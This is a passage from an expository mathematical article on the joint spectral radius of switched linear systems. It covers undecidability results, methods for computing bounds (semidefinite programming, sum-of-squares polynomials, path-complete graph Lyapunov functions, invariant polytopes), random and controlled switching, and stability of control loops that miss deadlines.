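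Mika Hirvensalo reduced the number of states to 25 in 2007. In 2015, Turlough Neary showed that the Post correspondence problem is undecidable for five pairs, although Rote later repaired a mistake in the proof. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, uses Neary's result and a more compact encoding to obtain even smaller automata.

| Result | States | Letters | What varies between instances |
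|---|---|---|---|
| Blondel and Canterini | 46 | 2 | transition matrices |
| Hirvensalo | 25 | 2 | transition matrices |
| Rote | 18 | 2 | transition matrices and starting distribution |
| Rote | 7 | 4 | transition matrices and starting distribution |
| Rote | 28 | 2 | starting distribution only |
| Rote | 7 | 6 | starting distribution only |

The automata with seven states and four letters each give five 7×7 matrices, one per letter plus the restart matrix. Packing them into two 35×35 matrices requires no change to the reduction, so boundedness is undecidable for pairs of 35×35 matrices.

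In the last row of the table, the six transition matrices are the same for every instance. With λ = 1/7 and one accepting state, the seventh matrix, the restart matrix, has a single nonzero row, 7πᵀ, so instances differ only in that row. Even for this family of seven-mode systems, no algorithm can decide boundedness. The six fixed matrices encode a set of rules for rewriting text, and π encodes the text to which the rules apply.

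The restart matrix and the packing matrices contain many zeros, but the non-strict question is undecidable even for pairs of matrices with only positive entries. Bui had conjectured this, and Rote points out that it follows from his automata. One version gives every state a positive output value instead of marking it as accepting or not, which makes the restart matrix positive. An adapted form of the reduction then shows that no algorithm can decide whether two positive matrices have ρ above 1. Products of positive matrices are always bounded when ρ = 1, so boundedness is also undecidable for these pairs.

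None of these results covers very small systems such as pairs of 2×2 matrices. Blondel and Canterini wrote in 2003 that they did not know whether emptiness was decidable even for automata with two states.

### Integer matrices

Boundedness is decidable if all the matrix entries are integers. Only finitely many integer matrices have norm below a given bound, so a set of them is product-bounded exactly when it has finitely many different products. Gérard Jacob, and independently Arnaldo Mandel and Imre Simon, showed in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether the number of products is finite.

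The test is simple for matrices with nonnegative integer entries. We can replace every entry above 2 with 2, both in the original matrices and after each multiplication, because whether an entry of a product is 0, 1 or larger depends only on whether the entries of the factors are 0, 1 or larger. This leaves at most 3^(d²) different d×d matrices, so a computer can list all the resulting products. If one of them has a 2 on its diagonal, repeating the corresponding product of the original matrices gives exponential growth.

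Products can also be unbounded when ρ = 1, but they grow more slowly. *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products*, by Jungers and colleagues, gives the criterion that some product must have positive entries at (i, i), (i, j) and (j, j) for two different positions i and j. The simplest example is M1 = [1 1; 0 1]. If the matrix describes how tokens move on a graph, each step returns a token to the first node and adds a copy of it to the second. Earlier copies stay at the second node, so the number of tokens there keeps rising.

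*Boundedness of k-Regular Sequences* (Lipnik, 2017) implements Mandel and Simon's test in the mathematics program SageMath. This implementation rejects the matrix [0.5 0; 1 0] with an error message because one entry is a fraction, even though the powers of the matrix tend to zero. When entries can be fractions, a bounded set of matrices can have infinitely many different products, so listing them may never end.

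Multiplying rational matrices by a common denominator D turns them into integer matrices, but it also multiplies ρ by D, so asking whether ρ is at most 1 becomes asking whether the new ρ is at most D. In the one-letter example with λ = 0.4, doubling the matrices gives [1 1; 1 1] and [0 0; 5 0]. Their joint spectral radius is √5 ≈ 2.236, and the question is whether this is at most 2. For nonnegative integer matrices, therefore, comparing ρ with 1 is easy, but no algorithm can compare it with an arbitrary whole number D given as part of the input.

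## What can be computed, how accurately and at what cost

Unless P = NP, no fast method can approximate ρ closely for every set of matrices. For some kinds of set, ρ is still easy to compute, and for the others, approximation methods trade accuracy against computing time. Most of these methods search for a norm or a Lyapunov function, which anyone can then use to check the resulting upper bound on ρ.

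### Sets with an easy answer

If all the modes are symmetric matrices, ρ is the largest spectral radius of a single mode. The Euclidean norm of a symmetric matrix equals its spectral radius, so the lower and upper bounds are equal for products of length 1. Jungers notes that the same holds for normal matrices (those that commute with their transposes), such as rotations.

The answer is the same for upper triangular matrices. They are in block triangular form with blocks of size 1, so ρ is the largest absolute value of any diagonal entry. The answer is also the same if a single change of coordinates makes all the modes triangular, which is always possible for commuting matrices if we allow complex coordinates. For two commuting modes A and B, we can also show this directly by reordering any product of length t as A^k B^(t−k), which grows no faster than the powers of A and B do. In all these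 cases, the switched system is stable exactly when each mode is stable on its own. The running pair belongs to none of these classes, since M1 is upper triangular and M2 is lower triangular.

Polynomial-time algorithms can also test whether ρ = 0 and, if the matrices have nonnegative integer entries, distinguish between ρ = 0, ρ = 1 and ρ > 1. Jungers shows that ρ is never strictly between 1 and 2^(1/n²) for such n×n matrices, because whenever ρ > 1, some product of at most n² of them has a diagonal entry of at least 2. The matrix sets built from probabilistic automata have no such known gap. For nonnegative integer matrices with ρ = 1, the largest products of length t grow like t^k for some whole number k below n, and k can be found in polynomial time.

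### Listing products and dropping most of them

The simplest method for a general set is the two-sided search, but m modes have m^t products of length t. Mohsen Maesumi reduced the number of products needed for the lower bound R(t)^(1/t) to about m^t/t by using the fact that moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its spectral radius.

Gustaf Gripenberg's 1996 branch-and-bound algorithm saves much more computation. Suppose the best lower bound so far is α and we can accept an error of δ. The algorithm drops every product whose norm per step is at most α + δ and extends only the remaining ones. Once none remain, ρ is at most α + δ, because any long product splits into dropped products plus a short remainder that does not affect the growth rate.

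For the running pair with a = 1, take δ = 0.05 and the largest row sum as the norm. The lower bound reaches 1.618 at length 2, so the threshold is 1.668, and all four products of that length are above it. Four products remain at each of lengths 3, 4 and 5, and none remain at length 6. The algorithm forms 38 products instead of the full 126 and shows that ρ is between 1.618 and 1.668. The saving depends on the matrices and on δ, and in the worst case the number of products still grows exponentially. Jungers reports that such methods can give good approximations in practice when the matrices are few and small.

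### One quadratic function

The other approach avoids long products. Since ρ is the infimum, over all norms, of the largest norm of a single mode, we can search a convenient family of norms for the best one. The most common family consists of the norms √(xᵀPx), where P is a positive-definite matrix. The points of norm 1 form an ellipsoid. Every mode A has norm at most γ in such a norm if

AᵀPA ⪯ γ²P,

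where X ⪯ Y means that Y − X has no negative eigenvalues. For a fixed γ, finding P is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix and the constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers handle such problems in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy, and bisection then finds the smallest γ. If it is below 1, xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. Solvers work with rounded numbers, but one can replace P by a nearby rational matrix and check the inequalities exactly.

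The best upper bound from an ellipsoidal norm exceeds ρ by a factor of at most √n for n×n matrices. The proof starts with a norm in which every mode has norm at most r, where r can be arbitrarily close to ρ. If K is the unit ball of this norm, a theorem of Fritz John gives an ellipsoid E that fits inside K and for which √n·E contains K. Each mode sends E into rK, which lies inside r√n·E, so its norm is at most r√n in the norm whose unit ball is E. A different argument gives a factor of √m for m modes, so for two modes the bound is at most about 41% too high in any dimension.

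The following pair, which comes from work by Tsuyoshi Ando and Mau-Hsiang Shih, attains this worst case:

A1 = [1 0; 1 0], A2 = [0 1; 0 −1].

A1 sends (x1, x2) to (x1, x1), and A2 sends it to (x2, −x2). Neither mode can increase a vector's largest absolute coordinate, so ρ is at most 1. A1 has eigenvalue 1, so ρ = 1.

Suppose a quadratic function V(x) = p·x1² + 2q·x1x2 + s·x2² grows by a factor of at most γ² under each mode. A1 sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), so p + 2q + s ≤ γ²p. A2 sends (0, 1) to (1, −1), so p − 2q + s ≤ γ²s. Adding the two gives 2(p + s) ≤ γ²(p + s), so γ ≥ √2. Ordinary length attains √2, so this is the best bound that a quadratic function can give. If we multiply both matrices by 0.8, the system is stable with ρ = 0.8, but we cannot prove this with a quadratic function.

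### Polynomials of higher degree

In *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares*, Parrilo and Jadbabaie (2007) replace the quadratic function with a polynomial of higher degree. Let V be a polynomial that is positive except at zero and whose terms all have degree 2d. If V(Ax) ≤ γ^(2d)·V(x) for every mode A and every x, then ρ ≤ γ. The factor is γ^(2d) because multiplying x by γ multiplies V by γ^(2d).

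For the pair above, a polynomial of degree 4 is enough. Let

V(x) = (x1² − x2²)² + ε(x1² + x2²)²

for a small ε > 0. Expanding both sides confirms that

(1 + ε)V(x) − V(A1x) = (x2² − x1² + ε(x1² + x2²))²,

and the formula for A2 is the same with x1 and x2 exchanged. The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative, and V grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε at each step. Since V has degree 4, ρ is at most (1 + ε)^(1/4). With ε = 0.01 this is 1.0025, and a smaller ε brings it as close to 1 as we like. Both modes send every state to one of the two diagonals, where V is very small. The curve V = 1 has four long arms along these diagonals and is not convex, so V does not come from a norm.

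Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is computationally hard in general. Parrilo and Jadbabaie therefore require V and each difference γ^(2d)·V(x) − V(Ax) to be sums of squares of polynomials, which guarantees that they are never negative. A polynomial of this kind is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z lists all products of d coordinates of x and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is again a semidefinite program.

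For m modes, the resulting bound exceeds ρ by a factor of at most m^(1/(2d)). Another guarantee replaces m with the number of different products of d coordinates, which is better when there are many modes in a low dimension. For fixed d, Parrilo and Jadbabaie estimate that the amount of computation grows like m·n^(6d), so doubling the dimension n would multiply it by 64 for quadratic functions and by 4,096 for polynomials of degree 4. They call this estimate coarse because solvers can exploit the special structure of these programs. For three random 4×4 matrices, the best quadratic function gave an upper bound of 9.761 and degree 4 gave 8.92, while a product of two matrices gave a lower bound of 8.9149.

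### A known accuracy from one large matrix

Blondel and Nesterov obtain a similar guarantee without any optimisation, from the spectral radius of a single matrix. Their bound starts from an operator B that acts on symmetric matrices:

B(X) = A1 X A1ᵀ + ... + Am X Amᵀ.

Starting with the identity and applying B repeatedly gives, after t steps, the sum of PPᵀ over all m^t products P of length t. No term can cancel another, because none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue. The trace of the sum is therefore at least as large as the contribution of the largest product, which is at least N(t)² in the Euclidean norm. It is also at most n·m^t·N(t)². Taking t-th roots and letting t grow gives

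ρ² ≤ ρ(B) ≤ m·ρ².

The square root of ρ(B) is thus an upper bound on ρ that is too high by a factor of at most √m.

To reduce this error, we can replace the state by the list of all products of k of its coordinates. For k = 2 and a state (x1, x2), the list is x1², x1x2, x2x1, x2². Each mode acts on this list as a linear rule too, and its matrix is called the k-th Kronecker power, or tensor power, of the original. The length of the list is the k-th power of the length of x, so the joint spectral radius of the new matrices is ρ^k. If B is now the operator for these matrices and p = 2k, the inequality becomes

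ρ ≤ ρ(B)^(1/p) ≤ m^(1/p)·ρ.

For the running pair with a = 1 and p = 2, B acts on the three different entries of X as the matrix [2 2 1; 1 2 1; 1 2 2]. Its spectral radius is 4.562, so ρ is between 1.510 and 2.136. With p = 4 the interval narrows to 1.525 to 1.813. Both intervals contain the exact value, 1.618, but using ordinary length already gave that value as an upper bound. Parrilo and Jadbabaie prove that the sum-of-squares bound of degree p is never worse than the bound from this method.

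With two modes, an error of at most 1% requires 2^(1/p) ≤ 1.01, and the smallest even p that satisfies this is 70. The lifted matrix has n^p rows if repeated products, such as x1x2 and x2x1, are kept separate. Parrilo and Jadbabaie remove the repeats without changing the bound, which reduces the number of rows to the binomial coefficient C(n + p − 1, p), the number of different products of p coordinates.

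| Power p | Largest possible error, two modes | Rows for n = 2 | Rows for n = 10 | Rows with repeats, n = 2 | Rows with repeats, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 3 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 19% | 5 | 715 | 16 | 10^4 |
| 8 | 9.1% | 9 | 24,310 | 256 | 10^8 |
| 16 | 4.4% | 17 | 2,042,975 | 65,536 | 10^16 |
| 32 | 2.2% | 33 | 3.5 × 10^8 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 10^32 |
| 70 | 1.0% | 71 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 10^70 |

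For 2×2 modes, 1% accuracy therefore requires the spectral radius of a 71×71 matrix, which is easy to compute. For 10×10 modes, a single vector of the required length would fill about 1.6 terabytes. The method is polynomial in n once m and the accuracy are fixed, but the exponent is about (ln m)/ε for a relative error ε, or 69 in this example. If n is fixed instead, the matrix size grows only like p^(n−1), so high accuracy is practical in very low dimensions. For two 2×2 modes, an error of 0.1% requires a matrix with 695 rows.

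### Several functions arranged on a graph

Instead of raising the degree, one can use several quadratic functions and switch between them. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*, describe which combinations prove stability. They draw a directed graph with one function at each node and one mode on each edge. An edge from node i to node j with mode A stands for the inequality

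V_j(Ax) ≤ γ²·V_i(x) for all x.

The graph is path-complete if, for every finite switching signal, some path through the graph has the signal's modes on its edges in the same order. The inequalities along that path then limit the state's growth over k steps to at most a constant times γ^k, so ρ ≤ γ. For quadratic functions and a fixed graph, semidefinite programming and bisection can again find the best γ.

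The simplest useful graph for two modes has one function for each mode that may act next. The Ando-Shih pair shows why this helps. Let

V1(x) = x1² + 0.02·x2² and V2(x) = 0.02·x1² + x2².

When mode 1 acts, the new state is (x1, x1), where both functions equal 1.02·x1², which is at most 1.02·V1(x). When mode 2 acts, both functions are at most 1.02·V2(x) at the new state. All four inequalities therefore hold with γ² = 1.02, so ρ is at most 1.01. Replacing 0.02 with a smaller number brings the bound closer to 1. The larger of V1 and V2 is a single Lyapunov function for both modes (after scaling by γ). The states where it is at most 1 form the overlap of two long ellipses that cross at right angles. This region is close to a square, the unit ball of the norm that gave the exact answer earlier. By contrast, using one quadratic function for all products of length t gives a bound of 2^(1/(2t)),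 which is not exact for any t.

For n×n matrices, this graph gives a bound that is too high by a factor of at most n^(1/4), however many modes there are. A larger graph has one function for each possible sequence of the next l − 1 modes, which takes m^(l−1) functions and m^l inequalities. Its bound is at least as good as the one from a single quadratic function for all products of length l, so the factor falls to at most n^(1/(2l)). Graphs that record past modes are called De Bruijn graphs, and those that record future modes, like this one, are their duals. Guaranteeing a bound within 1% for two 2×2 modes would take l = 35 and 17 billion functions, so the guarantee is much less useful here than the lifting bound.

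In practice, far smaller graphs often give the exact value, and the best graph depends on the matrices. An edge can also carry a product of several modes. One such graph has a single function that must decrease when mode 1 acts, when mode 1 and then mode 2 act, and when mode 2 acts twice. Any switching signal splits into these blocks, apart from at most one step at the start. For the pair [−1 −1; −4 0] and [3 3; −2 1], this graph gives the exact value, ρ = 3.9174, while the two-function graph gives 3.9224 and a polynomial of degree 4 gives 3.9241.

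Ahmadi and colleagues give another pair of 2×2 matrices whose joint spectral radius is harder to establish. Repeating a cycle of three steps in one mode and one step in the other gives a growth rate of 1.1644. To prove that no switching sequence grows faster, they needed a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree 14, or 32 quadratic functions on a De Bruijn graph, or 6 quadratic functions on a graph they designed for the purpose.

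The algorithm in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* chooses the graph. It solves the optimisation problem on a small graph and finds the tight edges, whose inequalities leave no slack in some direction. If a node has two or more tight outgoing edges, the function at that node may have to satisfy conflicting inequalities. The algorithm picks the node with the most tight outgoing edges, splits it into one copy for each node that its edges lead to, and solves the problem again. Splitting a node never makes the bound worse and keeps the graph path-complete.

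If no node has more than one tight outgoing edge, the upper bound equals ρ. Any cycles of tight edges are then separate, and the bound equals the growth rate of the product of modes around one of them, which is also a lower bound on ρ. There is no proof that the algorithm always reaches this point, and the program has to use a numerical tolerance to identify tight edges.

### Polytopes that give the exact value

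The invariant polytope algorithm starts from a guess about the best repeating pattern and tries to prove it right. Guglielmi and Protasov (2011), in *Exact computation of joint spectral characteristics of linear operators*, developed it from earlier polytope methods. The main steps are:

1. Search short products for the one with the highest growth rate r per step, and divide all modes by r.
2. Take the leading eigenvector v of that product, together with −v, as the first points.
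3. Apply every mode to the newest points. Discard each image that lies in the convex hull of the points found so far, and add the others.
4. Stop when a round adds no new points.

The modes then map the convex hull of the points into itself. If this polytope has a nonempty interior, it is the unit ball of a norm in which no original mode has norm above r. Hence ρ ≤ r, and the guessed product shows that ρ ≥ r.

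For the running pair with a = 1, the guess is that alternating M1 and M2 gives the fastest growth, with r = 1.618 and v = (1.618, 1). After both matrices are divided by r, M2 sends v to (1, 1.618) and M1 sends v to (1.618, 0.618). M1 sends (1, 1.618) back to v, and M2 sends it to (0.618, 1.618). All further images lie inside or on the edge of the octagon whose corners are these four points and their negatives, so the algorithm stops. This again proves that ρ = 1.618.

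If the guess is wrong, as it must be when no repeating pattern attains ρ, the scaled system has a joint spectral radius above 1 and the algorithm cannot finish. Even if the guess is right, the algorithm may never finish, because new corners can keep appearing.

An earlier algorithm by Protasov does not need a guess, but it only approximates the joint spectral radius. It repeatedly applies the modes to a polytope and replaces the result with a polytope that has a limited number of corners. According to Jungers, if the set of matrices has an extremal norm, the work for n×n matrices is a constant times ε^(−(n+1)/2), where ε is the relative error. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about 32 times the work for 2×2 matrices and more than 300,000 times the work for 10×10 matrices. The NP-hardness theorem does not rule out such an algorithm, because it does not cover matrices of a fixed size.

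Kozyakin describes another iterative method, for irreducible sets, which builds a Barabanov norm. Each round considers how much each vector is stretched, in the current norm, by the mode that stretches it most. The largest and smallest of these stretches over all vectors enclose ρ. The method then adjusts the norm using a number between these two bounds, and repeating this shrinks the interval towards ρ. Each round gives an error bound, so the user can stop at any time.

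### Run times, dimensions and software

*Iterative graph lifting* (2026) compared its automatic method with De Bruijn graphs on 500 random systems, each with six 2×2 modes. On a laptop, the automatic method was slightly slower on easy systems, though it still took less than a second, and much faster on the hardest one, taking 10.5 seconds instead of 2,165. The largest reduction in graph size was from 7,776 nodes to 36. For most systems, however, a small De Bruijn graph was enough, and the automatic method's graphs were strictly smaller in only 46 of the 500 cases.

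A second experiment used difficult systems with different numbers of modes and stopped the De Bruijn method after 30 minutes. The automatic method found a lower upper bound each time, always within 40 seconds:

| Modes | Upper bound, automatic graph | Nodes | Upper bound, De Bruijn graph | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82388 | 25 | 1.82476 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 2.31039 | 26 | 2.31065 | 1,296 |
| 8 | 2.09257 | 29 | 2.09288 | 512 |
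| 10 | 2.5635 | 73 | 2.58689 | 1,000 |

The 500-system experiment, at least, says little about systems with many state variables, because all its matrices were 2×2.

Polytope methods work in higher dimensions. *Invariant polytopes of linear operators with applications to regularity of wavelets* (2015) reports that the algorithm finds the exact value for the vast majority of matrix families in dimensions up to 20, and up to 100 and higher when the matrices are nonnegative. Guglielmi and Protasov had already reported the figure of 20 in 2011, based on numerical experiments.

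The tests of Ahmadi and colleagues, also from 2011, ran on a 2.5 GHz PC. For a pair of 20×20 matrices that comes from counting binary words that avoid certain repetitions, a graph with three quadratic functions gave the joint spectral radius, 2.51793404, to machine precision in about one second. For a pair of 9×9 matrices from the study of wavelets, a single quadratic function took 0.15 seconds and gave an upper bound that was at most 0.18% too high, although the worst-case guarantee for two modes allows 41%. A graph with nine functions took 3.7 seconds and reduced the gap to about 0.005%.

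Many of these methods are available in the JSR Toolbox, a free package for the mathematics program MATLAB. Kozyakin considers a later MATLAB package, Thomas Mejstrik's t-toolboxs, probably the most developed collection of algorithms. Mejstrik also wrote *Improved invariant polytope algorithm and applications* (2018). Kozyakin points out that MATLAB is a commercial program and that the package mainly computes ρ, so getting an extremal norm from it takes extra work. He supplies shorter Python code for building such norms.

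### No fixed size of certificate is enough

It would be convenient if some fixed degree or number of functions were enough for all stable systems with, say, two 2×2 modes. A single semidefinite program of known size would then decide stability. Ahmadi and Jungers (2015), in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, prove that this is impossible. For every whole number d, there are stable systems with two modes, all of the same fixed dimension, that have none of the following:

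- a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree at most d;
- a Lyapunov function whose unit ball is a polytope with at most d facets;
- a piecewise quadratic Lyapunov function with at most d pieces.

Kozyakin proved in 1990 that no finite combination of polynomial inequalities in the matrix entries describes the stable pairs. It follows that no fixed degree of polynomial is enough to certify every stable pair. If degree d were enough, a pair would be stable exactly when some list of coefficients gives a degree-d polynomial that is positive and decreases under both modes for every nonzero x. Tarski's procedure can eliminate "some" and "every" from this condition, leaving a finite combination of polynomial inequalities in the matrix entries alone, which would contradict Kozyakin's theorem. The same argument works for polytopes with at most d facets.

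Ahmadi and Jungers also show that a set has the finiteness property if it has an extremal Lyapunov function made of finitely many algebraic pieces, such as a polynomial or polytopic function. For a pair whose fastest-growing signal never repeats, such functions can therefore give upper bounds arbitrarily close to ρ but cannot attain it.

The degree can be bounded if the bound may depend on how far ρ is below 1. Parrilo and Jadbabaie's guarantee implies that every two-mode system with ρ ≤ 0.99 has a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function of degree 70, whatever its dimension. Degree 8 is enough for ρ ≤ 0.9, and a quadratic function is enough for ρ ≤ 0.7. The systems that need arbitrarily high degrees must therefore have ρ arbitrarily close to 1. For 10×10 modes, a polynomial of degree 8 has 24,310 coefficients, while one of degree 70 has about 2 × 10^11. A computer can find a certificate of the first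 size but cannot even store one of the second, so a wider stability margin can determine whether the computation is feasible.

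## Switching that is random, chosen or restricted

The joint spectral radius describes the worst case, as if an adversary picked the mode at every step. Many systems have no adversary. The modes may change at random, a controller may choose them to help, or a rule may forbid some sequences. Each assumption has its own growth rate, and for the running pair the rates differ noticeably:

| Who picks the mode | Name of the growth rate | Running pair, per step | State tends to zero for a below |
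|---|---|---|---|
| an adversary | joint spectral radius | 1.618a | 0.618 |
| an adversary who must keep each mode for at least two steps | constrained joint spectral radius | 1.554a | 0.644 |
| a fair coin | exponential of the Lyapunov exponent | 1.486a | 0.673 |
| a helpful controller | lower spectral radius | a | 1 |

Restricting which switching sequences an adversary can choose leaves the problem about as hard as before. The problem becomes harder when the switching is random or chosen by a controller trying to stabilize the system, because no algorithm can then approximate the growth rate for every set of matrices.

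### Random switching

Suppose the mode at each step is random, with fixed probabilities and independent of past modes. The top Lyapunov exponent λ is the limit, as t grows, of the average of (1/t)·log‖P‖ over random products P of length t. With probability 1, the norm of a long random product grows at the rate e^λ per step. If λ is negative, the state tends to zero with probability 1.

Sturman and Thiffeault (2017), in *Lyapunov exponents for the random product of two shears*, study M1 and M2 chosen by a fair coin, as a model of devices that stir a fluid at random. They cut the random product into blocks, each a run of one mode followed by a run of the other, with an average length of four steps. The norm of a block is an upper bound on how much it stretches the state. There is also a lower bound on how much it stretches any state that an earlier block could have produced. Averaging the logarithms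 of these two bounds over all run lengths puts the growth rate of the running pair between 1.44a and 1.50a, and a numerical calculation gives 1.486a. At a = 0.65, switching by coin flip therefore drives the state to zero with probability 1, although alternating the modes makes it diverge.

Exact formulas exist only for special cases, such as some pairs of 2×2 matrices in which one is singular. Almost all the results and algorithms that Sturman and Thiffeault survey require matrices without negative entries. Tsitsiklis and Blondel quote the probabilist John Kingman, who in 1973 gave the calculation of this constant "pride of place" among the unsolved problems of his field.

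Requiring the average of |x(t)|² to tend to zero is stricter but much easier to check, because it is enough to track the average X of the matrix x(t)x(t)ᵀ. Each step replaces X with the sum of the terms p·AXAᵀ, where p is the probability of mode A. This update is linear, so the requirement holds exactly when the update's spectral radius is below 1, which can be checked in polynomial time. For the running pair, the root-mean-square length grows at a rate of 1.510a per step, so it tends to zero when a is below 0.662. Any system that passes this test also converges with probability 1. The converse fails when a is between 0.662 and 0.673, because almost every run converges but rare runs grow so much that the average diverges.

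### Switching chosen to help

The lower spectral radius is the limit of s(t)^(1/t), where s(t) is the smallest norm of any product of t matrices from the set. Jungers calls it the joint spectral subradius. It is below 1 exactly when some finite product has spectral radius below 1. Repeating such a product drives every state to zero.

For the running pair, the minimum is a. M1 and M2 have determinant 1, so every product of them also has determinant 1 and therefore has spectral radius at least 1. Using either mode forever attains the minimum.

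This definition requires one sequence that works for all starting states. A controller that chooses each mode based on the current state may do better, as an example by David Stanford shows. One mode halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and the other rotates the plane by 30 degrees. Both have determinant 1, so no fixed sequence shrinks every state. But at most five rotations bring any given state within 15 degrees of the first axis, and the first mode then shortens it by at least 29%. Repeating this drives the state to zero.

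*Stabilizability and lower spectral radius for linear switched systems with singular matrices* (Dettmann and Zhang, 2026) proves that knowing the state can improve the best rate by at most a factor of m, the number of modes. The best rate is hard to find. If the turn in Stanford's example is 45 degrees instead of 30, the rate lies between 0.707 and 0.974, and *Beta representations with minimal mean digit* (Dettmann, 2026) gives no narrower range.

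### Why no algorithm can approximate either rate

Tsitsiklis and Blondel's second theorem shows that, for any fixed absolute error K and relative error L below 1, no algorithm can approximate the lower spectral radius g of every pair of integer matrices to within K + L·g. This holds even for very large errors, such as K = 1,000,000 and L = 99%. It also holds if g is instead e^λ for random switching that gives both modes a positive probability.

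The proof uses the mortality problem. A set of matrices is mortal if some finite product of them is zero. In 1970, Michael Paterson used Post's correspondence problem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a finite set of 3×3 integer matrices is mortal. In *When is a pair of matrices mortal?*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1996) combined such a set into two larger matrices, using the same construction as in their later boundedness proof. With seven word pairs in Post's problem, this makes mortality undecidable for pairs of 48×48 integer matrices. The 1996 preprint gives 33×33, but the 1997 paper uses the larger size. The size is 6k + 6 for k word pairs, so Neary's later proof that Post's problem is undecidable for five pairs lowers it to 36×36.

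One construction replaces each matrix A in a pair of integer matrices with a block-diagonal matrix whose blocks are cA and a single number d, where c is much larger than d.

- If the original pair is mortal, a helpful controller can use the zero product to wipe out the large block, which leaves only powers of d. A random signal also contains this product sooner or later, with probability 1. Both growth rates are therefore exactly d.
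- If the pair is not mortal, every product of t original matrices has a nonzero integer entry. In the new system this entry is multiplied by c^t, so both growth rates are at least c.

With K = 10 and L = 1/2, we can take d = 1 and c = 44. The algorithm would have to return at most 11.5 for a mortal pair and at least 12 for any other pair, so it would decide mortality. The argument does not apply to the joint spectral radius, because an adversary would avoid the zero product.

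Simulating random switching does not get around the theorem. If only one product of 1,000 factors is zero, fair coin flips produce it starting at any given step with probability 2^(−1000). A simulation would show growth at a rate of at least c for as long as anyone could run it, although the true long-run rate is d.

It is also undecidable whether some product of two given matrices is stable. For integer matrices this follows from the undecidability of mortality, because the powers of a stable integer matrix are integer matrices that tend to zero, so one of them must be zero. A search will find a stable product if there is one, but no algorithm can always recognise that there is none.

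If the matrices have no negative entries, mortality depends only on which entries are zero. There are finitely many patterns of zeros, so an algorithm can decide mortality by listing them. The problem is still NP-hard, and so is approximating the two growth rates for these matrices.

### Why the best case can jump

Finite products give both upper and lower bounds on the joint spectral radius. Jungers shows that for the lower spectral radius, the smallest norm and the smallest spectral radius among products of a given length both give upper bounds. No matter how many products a computer checks, a longer one may shrink the state much faster.

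A small change in the matrices can create such a product. In an example from Jungers, the first mode is M1 and the second sends (x1, x2) to (0, x2 − x1/k) for some whole number k. The second mode leaves the state in the form (0, y). Applying M1 k times then gives (ky, y), which the second mode sends to zero. The lower spectral radius is therefore 0 for every k. As k grows, the second mode approaches the map from (x1, x2) to (0, x2). In this limit neither mode changes x2, so the lower spectral radius is 1.

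When k is one million, changing one entry by a millionth lowers the rate from 1 to 0, but the shortest product with spectral radius 0 has 1,000,001 factors. All shorter products give upper bounds above 0.9999. The growth rate also jumps under random switching, because the pattern that sends the state to zero eventually occurs.

A small change to the matrices can make the lower spectral radius drop suddenly but not rise suddenly, because if a product shrinks the state at a certain rate, a slightly changed version of that product shrinks it at nearly the same rate. *Continuity properties of the lower spectral radius* (2013) shows that, among sets of invertible 2×2 matrices, the lower spectral radius is continuous at every set whose matrices all have determinant 1. This includes M1 and M2.

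### Restricted switching

A rule that restricts switching can often be written as an automaton, a graph whose edges are labeled with modes. A switching signal is allowed if it matches the labels along some path through the graph. The constrained joint spectral radius is the limit, as t goes to infinity, of the largest norm of an allowed product of t matrices, raised to the power 1/t.

Suppose that each controller in the running pair must act for at least two steps before the other can take over. The automaton has four nodes, which record which controller is acting and whether it has already acted twice. The fastest regular alternation uses each mode twice, and

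M1²·M2² = [5 2; 2 1]

has spectral radius 3 + 2√2 = 5.828. This product takes four steps, so the growth rate is 1.554a per step.

No irregular signal produces faster growth. Every allowed signal consists of runs of at least two steps, except that the first and last runs may be shorter. A run of k steps in either mode has Euclidean norm a^k·(k + √(k² + 4))/2. For k = 2 this is 2.414a², or 1.554a per step, and longer runs have a smaller norm per step. The constrained joint spectral radius is therefore 1.554a. At a = 0.63, the pair is unstable under arbitrary switching but stable under the two-step rule.

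A longer minimum helps more. At a = 0.9, a minimum of 34 steps makes the running pair stable, but 33 is not enough. If each mode in a finite set is stable on its own, a long enough minimum always makes the switched system stable, because every sufficiently long run of one mode shrinks the state.

In general, storing the automaton's position in the state turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, do this with an automaton in which each node has at most one outgoing edge per mode. The new state has one block for each node, with x(t) in the current node's block and zeros in the others. When a mode acts, its new matrix multiplies x(t) by the old matrix and moves the result to the next node's block. If the automaton does not allow the mode, the new matrix sends the state to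 zero, so forbidden signals cannot contribute to growth.

The ordinary joint spectral radius of the new matrices equals the constrained one of the old matrices. For the two-step rule, the 2×2 modes become 8×8 matrices. All the methods for computing bounds on ρ still apply, but to larger matrices. The hardness results also apply, since arbitrary switching is the special case in which the automaton has one node and allows every mode. A particular restriction can still make the problem easy. For example, if it allows only one repeating pattern, the problem reduces to computing the spectral radius of a single product.

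### Control loops that miss deadlines

A digital controller must finish a computation in every sampling period. On a busy processor it sometimes finishes late, and the actuator then has no new command. The loop therefore switches between two matrices, H when the controller meets the deadline and M when it misses.

Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, ask how many deadlines in a row a control loop can miss and remain stable. If it can miss at most n in a row, every signal splits into blocks of up to n misses followed by a met deadline. The blocks can come in any order, so the loop is stable exactly when the set H, HM, ..., HMⁿ has a joint spectral radius below 1. Some ways of handling a late computation need a few extra matrices, because the controller then acts on old measurements.

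They applied this to an electric motor for car steering with a sampling period of 10 microseconds. After a missed deadline, the actuator receives either zero or its previous command. The processor can stop the late computation, let it continue and skip the next one, or let it continue and queue the next one behind it.

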